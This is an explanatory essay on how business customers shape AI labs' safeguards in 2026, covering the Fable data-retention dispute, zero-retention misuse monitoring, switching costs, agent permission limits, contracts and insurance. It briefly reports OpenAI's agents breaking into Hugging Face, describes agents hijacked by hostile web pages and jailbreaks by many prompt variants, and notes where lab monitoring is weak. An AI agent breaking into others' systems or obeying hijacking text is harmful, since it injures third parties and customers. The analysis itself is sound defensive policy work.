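Some business customers worry that a lab does too little to stop hijacked agents and criminal misuse, while others find that its safeguards block legitimate work or put confidential data at risk. The best-documented dispute of 2026 between labs and their large customers was about confidential data and began with a safeguard against misuse.

### The companies that restricted Fable

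In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that large firms were demanding new guarantees from labs or cutting back their use of some models. The firms feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property.

Infobae's *Nvidia, Palantir y más empresas le están cerrando la puerta* (2026) reports that Nvidia limited Fable to less sensitive work, such as open-source projects, and preferred its own Nemotron models for central tasks such as tracking its supply chain. It also reports that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, left Fable out of its products for customers. Palantir first wanted a binding promise of zero data retention, which means that a lab keeps no copy of a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. In the meantime, Palantir kept offering OpenAI's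 Astra under explicit zero-retention terms.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work, according to NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and none of the three companies immediately answered questions from Reuters.

All three restrictions concerned confidentiality. The companies objected to a rule Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June, under which it keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. In one common technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through.

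Some security specialists had little sympathy for the companies. In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, John Strand, who owns a security firm, called their reaction "kind of insane" and compared it to early fears about cloud storage. He is right that security teams depend on logs, but Forrester noted in June that Anthropic's rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, and that they could not opt out. Because Anthropic had set aside those agreements, Palantir had a good reason to ask for an irrevocable promise.

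Both labs say they don't train models on business customers' data by default. They do collect metadata, which records how customers use the service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that customers find it hard to learn exactly what those records contain. Even if a lab is honest, an intruder could steal the confidential prompts it stores.

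### Bargaining for better terms

Anthropic wrote in an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that its data-retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It kept the rule because it considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

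OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would look for patterns of misuse without letting its staff read the conversations. Around the start of September, Anthropic announced a similar system and offered eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready. Anthropic consulted more than 100 organisations, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

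| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations stay | On the customer's infrastructure, or at OpenAI under keys that only the customer holds | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this option |
| Who investigates an alert | The customer, which may share material with OpenAI | The customer's own staff, with no need for review by Anthropic employees |
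| What the lab does | Receives the type and severity of the activity, and can act against the account | Runs the automated detection and sends alerts to the customer |
| Timetable announced | Rollout to begin in September 2026 | Rollout in phases from autumn 2026 |

Large customers got Anthropic to change an important safeguard in about twelve weeks. They could see the problem in their contracts, they knew what they wanted instead, and a rival was offering it. Jailbreaks rarely meet any of these conditions.

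The new systems might be better than the old rule because they could catch misuse without giving the lab a large store of confidential text. They should work well when a criminal steals a customer's login, since the customer will want to stop the intruder. They are weaker when the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because Anthropic's alert would go to the people responsible. Such misuse is unlikely at a large bank, and attackers who open ordinary accounts still face the standard 30-day rule.

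The interim arrangement is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated in November for Fable 5.2, still gives eligible customers a temporary option to use zero retention for their own internal applications. Filters check this traffic in real time, but Anthropic can't search past conversations that weren't kept. The company had called this kind of search essential, but gave it up for some customers before the replacement was ready.

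These arrangements also affect victims of attacks. A hospital that wants a lab's logs as evidence may have to ask another of the lab's customers for them, or may find that no logs exist. Such hospitals had no obvious representative in the talks.

### What it takes to change models

Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. The site asked people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of all respondents, 47% said yes. Among those whose companies had made a swap:

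- 70% said it took a few weeks or more of engineering work beyond changing the model itself
- 36% said it took more than a month
- 13% said it took almost no effort
- 45% said that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model.

About a sixth of all respondents, then, worked at a company that had spent more than a month on a swap. These figures are rough. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* says the site's June surveys used self-selected samples of 101 to 157 people. If the October survey was a similar size, only 47 to 74 respondents described a swap, and chance alone could put the 36% figure off by 11 to 14 points. People who had struggled with a swap may also have been more willing to answer.

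Companies have trouble switching models because they build software around how one model behaves. Engineers write instructions, connect tools and design tests to suit that model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that a new model may act differently in software built for the old one. PayPal found that it had to repeat further training on its own examples for each new model, so it decided to do less of that training. Many companies also use a gateway, software that lets them choose a different model by changing one line of code, but they still have to check that everything works afterwards.

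These switching costs can let a lab neglect some security weaknesses without losing customers. Suppose switching models takes four engineers six weeks, at $4,000 a week each, and the customer expects to switch again after six months. The switch costs $96,000, so the new model has to be worth at least $16,000 a month more than the old one. If the customer values a lab's missing safeguard at $10,000 a month, it will complain to the lab but keep using its model.

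The survey can't show how often companies leave a lab over security. Marshall notes that VentureBeat didn't ask why companies had changed models, and an upgrade from one of Anthropic's models to the next would presumably count as a swap. Price is a common reason to move. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, priced 20% lower per token than the version it replaced. In a July survey of at least 500 senior leaders in the United States, EY (2026) found that 98% of those whose organisations paid for AI by the token had reconsidered their approach because of the cost. But 37% were considering a wider rollout and only 15% a smaller one.

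An August survey offers some evidence of what companies did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 53 of the 162 companies that named a main platform for building agents chose OpenAI's, 39 chose Google's and 18 chose Anthropic's. OpenAI's was therefore the most popular choice a month after the breach became public. The survey doesn't show whether the breach drove customers away, because there is no comparable figure from before July, and companies that need weeks to change models could hardly have left by August.

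Overall spending doesn't suggest that customers are waiting for better safeguards either. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion deploying AI this year, more than four times the whole market a year earlier. The venture firm has invested in Anthropic and benefits from optimism about the market, but even half that growth would be hard to reconcile with a widespread boycott.

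A customer can also move only part of its work, as Nvidia did with Fable. This is easier for a company that already uses several suppliers. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 68% of companies used Google Cloud or Gemini for AI in production and 41% used OpenAI, so at least 9% used both. The lab can see a partial move in its revenue, though outsiders will rarely notice it.

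### Running a model in-house

Strand advises companies that can't accept 30 days of logs to run an open-weight model on their own machines, as his firm does for particularly sensitive work. Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, mainly uses open models on separate internal networks, according to Infobae. Hugging Face also ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to analyse the July attack.

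Running a model locally protects a company's confidentiality, and the model can't be withdrawn overnight, as Fable 5 was in June. The company also decides which requests the model should refuse. But it has to take over the lab's work of securing the machines, watching for misuse by staff and testing whether hostile text can hijack its agents. When researchers discover a new attack, no lab will automatically update the model to resist it. The model will also be somewhat less capable, since AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

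Hardware may be less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for large companies. In VentureBeat's September survey, 81% of companies with AI in production said the graphics processors they used sat idle at least half the time. But some of those chips may be rented, too small for a leading model, or idle only at night. Knowledge could be a bigger problem, since 27% of the companies that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Those companies probably aren't ready to take over a lab's safety work.

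### Limiting what agents may do

Customers can reduce the damage from a hijacked agent without waiting for the lab to change the model. They can give the agent read-only access to most files, keep it away from passwords, block its messages to unfamiliar addresses, and require a person to approve payments or changes to important systems.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's failure rate was 0.21%. At that rate, attackers would hijack an agent about twice a year if it met 1,000 hostile web pages in that time. If a person has to approve every payment and catches nine out of ten fraudulent ones, a fraudulent payment would get through about once every five years. Real attackers may succeed more often than OpenAI's tests suggest. Reviewers may also catch fewer than nine out of ten, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them carefully.

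Companies seem to have become more cautious over the summer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% allowed agents to make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%.

With 100 respondents in each survey, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 13 points, so a fall of 19 points is probably not just noise. But self-selected samples can differ from month to month in ways that this calculation ignores. The figure also combines what companies already do with what they plan to do, so some may only have postponed a plan after reading about the Hugging Face breach, without removing any permissions from their agents.

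If companies did tighten their controls, they acted much as Tsoy's model predicts, with each one paying separately for protection that the lab could have supplied once for all of them. The limits companies put on agents often protect other people's files as well as their own.

### Contracts and insurance

When these measures failed, the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2025 gave customers little basis for recovering their losses from the lab. Both labs disclaimed most warranties and capped most claims at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both promised to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but neither made a comparable promise for break-ins by a hijacked agent. Customers also agreed to cover some claims arising from their own use of the service. Labs revise these terms, and a large customer can negotiate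 different ones.

If a company pays a lab $300,000 a year and loses $5 million when a hijacked agent leaks its clients' records, it could recover at most 6% of the loss under such a cap, even if it proved the lab was at fault. But the lab could also lose the customer's future fees, and for prompt injection that threat could easily matter more than what the lab would owe under the contract.

The cap applies only between the lab and its customer. A hospital that never signed the contract can sue for its full loss, but it then faces the problems of proof in such a case.

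Since 2025 insurers have both withdrawn cover for AI and begun to sell it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures other people or damages their property, so a company whose policy has such an exclusion may have to pay by itself if its AI agent harms someone outside the company. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses caused by AI tools performing worse than they should.

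Insurers have good reason to be wary, because one faulty model can affect thousands of policyholders at once. If 10,000 companies each have a 0.1% chance of a loss in a given year and those losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If the losses happen only when a model they all use fails, the insurer has no claims in most years and 10,000 in the year it fails. The average is the same in both cases, but the insurer can plan for the claims only when the losses are independent.

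The hospital attacked by a criminal gang would normally claim under a cyber policy, which usually covers a break-in whether or not the attacker used AI. Suppose the policy pays up to $5 million of the $12 million loss. The hospital has to pay the remaining $7 million, other policyholders fund the $5 million through their premiums, and the lab pays nothing unless someone traces the attack to its model. The insurer could sue the lab to recover its money, but it would need the same evidence the hospital would need to sue.

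Insurance therefore compensates some victims without putting much pressure on labs. Insurers can put more pressure on their own policyholders, for example by refusing to cover companies that don't use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many small organisations would be refused because they haven't set it up.

### Why small organisations can't do this alone

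In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call organizations "trailing-edge" when they depend on old software, have too few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

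This neglect is sometimes reasonable. Skilled attackers are scarce, and they prefer victims worth the effort. Suppose a break-in at a small clinic takes $20,000 worth of skilled labour and has a one in ten chance of producing a $50,000 ransom. The expected return is only $5,000, so a rational criminal goes elsewhere and the clinic saves money by doing very little about security. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $2,000, the same clinic becomes a profitable target.

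The clinic's directors may not notice until the first attack succeeds. Murphy and Stone observe that such organisations tend to raise security spending sharply only after a breach, and expect many to respond to AI in the same way. These organisations also bear only part of the loss, since a company that leaks its customers' card numbers rarely pays for all the trouble it causes them.

AI can also help defenders, so cheaper attacks will not necessarily lead to more successful ones. Murphy and Stone cite Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that increased investment by both sides favors attackers when investment starts low and defenders when it starts high. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so a defender who finds only a few flaws remains exposed, while one who invests enough can in principle find nearly all of them.

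Murphy and Stone acknowledge that this account is simplified, because real systems keep changing and flaws differ in importance. But it still explains why better tools could help Google and leave a clinic behind. Google's engineers can use a new tool to repair software within weeks, while the clinic may need the manufacturer's permission to update the computer attached to an old scanner.

None of the options above suits such an organisation. It spends too little with any lab to bargain for special terms. It can't run GLM-5.2, and it probably has no one to design limits for an agent. It may not be a lab's customer at all, in which case it has no business to take elsewhere. Somebody with more money or authority, such as a government, an insurer or its software supplier, has to act on its behalf.

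### The letter of August 2026

On 27 August more than 100 companies and other signatories published an open letter calling for such help. According to the Irish Times, they warned that AI-enabled attacks put hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure behind the internet at risk. They thought defenders had only a short time to prepare, possibly months.

They asked something of almost everyone, as CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* describes:

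- Labs should fund training, secure their models adequately and give defenders responsible access to them. Hospitals and infrastructure providers should get the best models.
- Every organisation should make security a priority, which may mean replacing old systems.
- Security companies should keep testing defences against new AI abilities.
- Governments should coordinate the work and pay for defence at local, national and international levels.

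The signatories also wanted organisations to share information about threats, and to measure progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. These measures are better than counting donated credits or discovered flaws, because attackers can still use a flaw that nobody has repaired.

But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the letter alongside banks such as Citi and Capital One, the card companies Visa and Mastercard, and security firms such as CrowdStrike, so this was hardly customers confronting their suppliers. The labs were asking themselves for things they already did to some extent through their trusted-access schemes. The request to secure their models would cost them most, and they can decide for themselves what counts as "adequately".

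The banks' talks with Anthropic over data retention are a better example of joint pressure. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center, an American body for companies whose failure could threaten the wider economy, worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and encryption keys and when a person could look at a conversation. As buyers, they asked for specific terms and got a product designed to meet them. Nobody has yet published a comparable list of demands on jailbreaks that includes repair times and outside retests.

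### Whether leaving disciplines a lab

Unhappy customers threaten a lab most when they can see the problem, suffer from it themselves and find a better alternative. Hijacked agents harm the customers who use them, but those customers can't always see the problem or find a better alternative. If a bank's agent leaks client data and a rival lab's agent performs clearly better in tests, the bank can move the work within weeks or months. The threat is real even if few customers leave, because a lab can lose a large contract at the next renewal.

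None of the companies in the retention dispute restricted Fable because criminals might use it to attack other people. A company that left for that reason would go to the trouble of switching and protect nobody, since the criminals could keep using the model.

The risk of losing customers can even make weaker safeguards more profitable. Suppose a lab could install a stricter filter against hacking. The filter would prevent $50 million of expected harm to strangers, but its false refusals would drive away business customers who bring in $20 million. If the lab bears a tenth of the harm through lawsuits and bad publicity, installing the filter saves it $5 million but loses it $20 million in revenue. The lab then has a financial reason to leave the filter out, although installing it would be better for society.

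Now suppose the same lab could fix a weakness that lets attackers hijack its customers' agents, and that customers worth $20 million would leave if it didn't. The lab would then save money by making any fix that cost less than $20 million. If better gateways made switching so easy that twice as many customers would leave in each case, the lab would have twice as much reason both to fix the weakness and to avoid the stricter filter.

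High switching costs give a lab more freedom to impose safeguards its customers dislike, because those customers can't leave quickly. Anthropic may have relied on this in June, when it introduced the retention rule with its strongest public model. But high switching costs also let a lab neglect security weaknesses, so they help third parties only when the lab already wants to protect them.

Customer pressure doesn't have to weaken safeguards if a lab can find a better design. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says it acted on customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. If a more precise filter allows a programmer's harmless request but still blocks an attacker's, the lab can please its customers without putting anyone else at risk. The danger comes when the lab can't tell the two requests apart and customers, few of whom will ever see what the attackers do, press it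 to allow both.

Some buyers have their own reasons to care about misuse. Banks lose money when criminals use a lab's model to attack them, even if they buy from a different lab, and they have already shown that they can bargain together. They could make part of their spending depend on how quickly a lab fixes reported jailbreaks, with an outside tester confirming each fix. Any bank that refused to take part would still benefit, which gives the others a reason to hesitate. A national health service has a stronger reason to ask for these terms, because it buys AI models in bulk and also pays for the hospitals that attackers shut down.
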